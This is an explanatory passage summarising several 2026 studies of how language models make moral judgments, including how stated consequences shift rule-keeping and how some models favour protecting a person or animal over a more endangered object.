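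Experiments show that language models respond to both rules and consequences. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which they could keep or break a moral rule, and 19 usually kept it. Spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, or the harm it would prevent, made most models somewhat more likely to break it. This and two other kinds of added context typically shifted responses by 5 to 15 percentage points.

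In one scenario, about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm, some models reversed their choice completely. Sauter and Schirmer say these models treat consequences as "absolute overrides", but this striking result comes from a single example. Mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety also produced complete reversals in that scenario, so a reversal need not mean that a model is calculating. The researchers kept the number of people the same in each version, so the experiment did not test sensitivity to scope. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models gave the same answer with and without stated consequences in 73 to 97 per cent of dilemmas.

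Other models put protecting a person or animal ahead of preventing larger physical consequences. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about cases such as a healthy girl playing in ankle-deep water beside a submerged camera. GPT-5.6 Sol attended first to the person or animal in 31 per cent of its answers, although the person or animal was at low risk and the object was being damaged. None of the four human raters did this.

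Some models correctly judged the object to be at greater risk and still chose the person or animal. Inserting a general rule that people or animals come before property into four models' reasoning made this choice 19 to 38 percentage points more common, while reminders of the facts shifted choices towards the object by at most about 5 points. Moving the girl first does little harm, and the rule is good when a person is in danger, but it is less useful when the girl is safe and only the camera needs rescuing.
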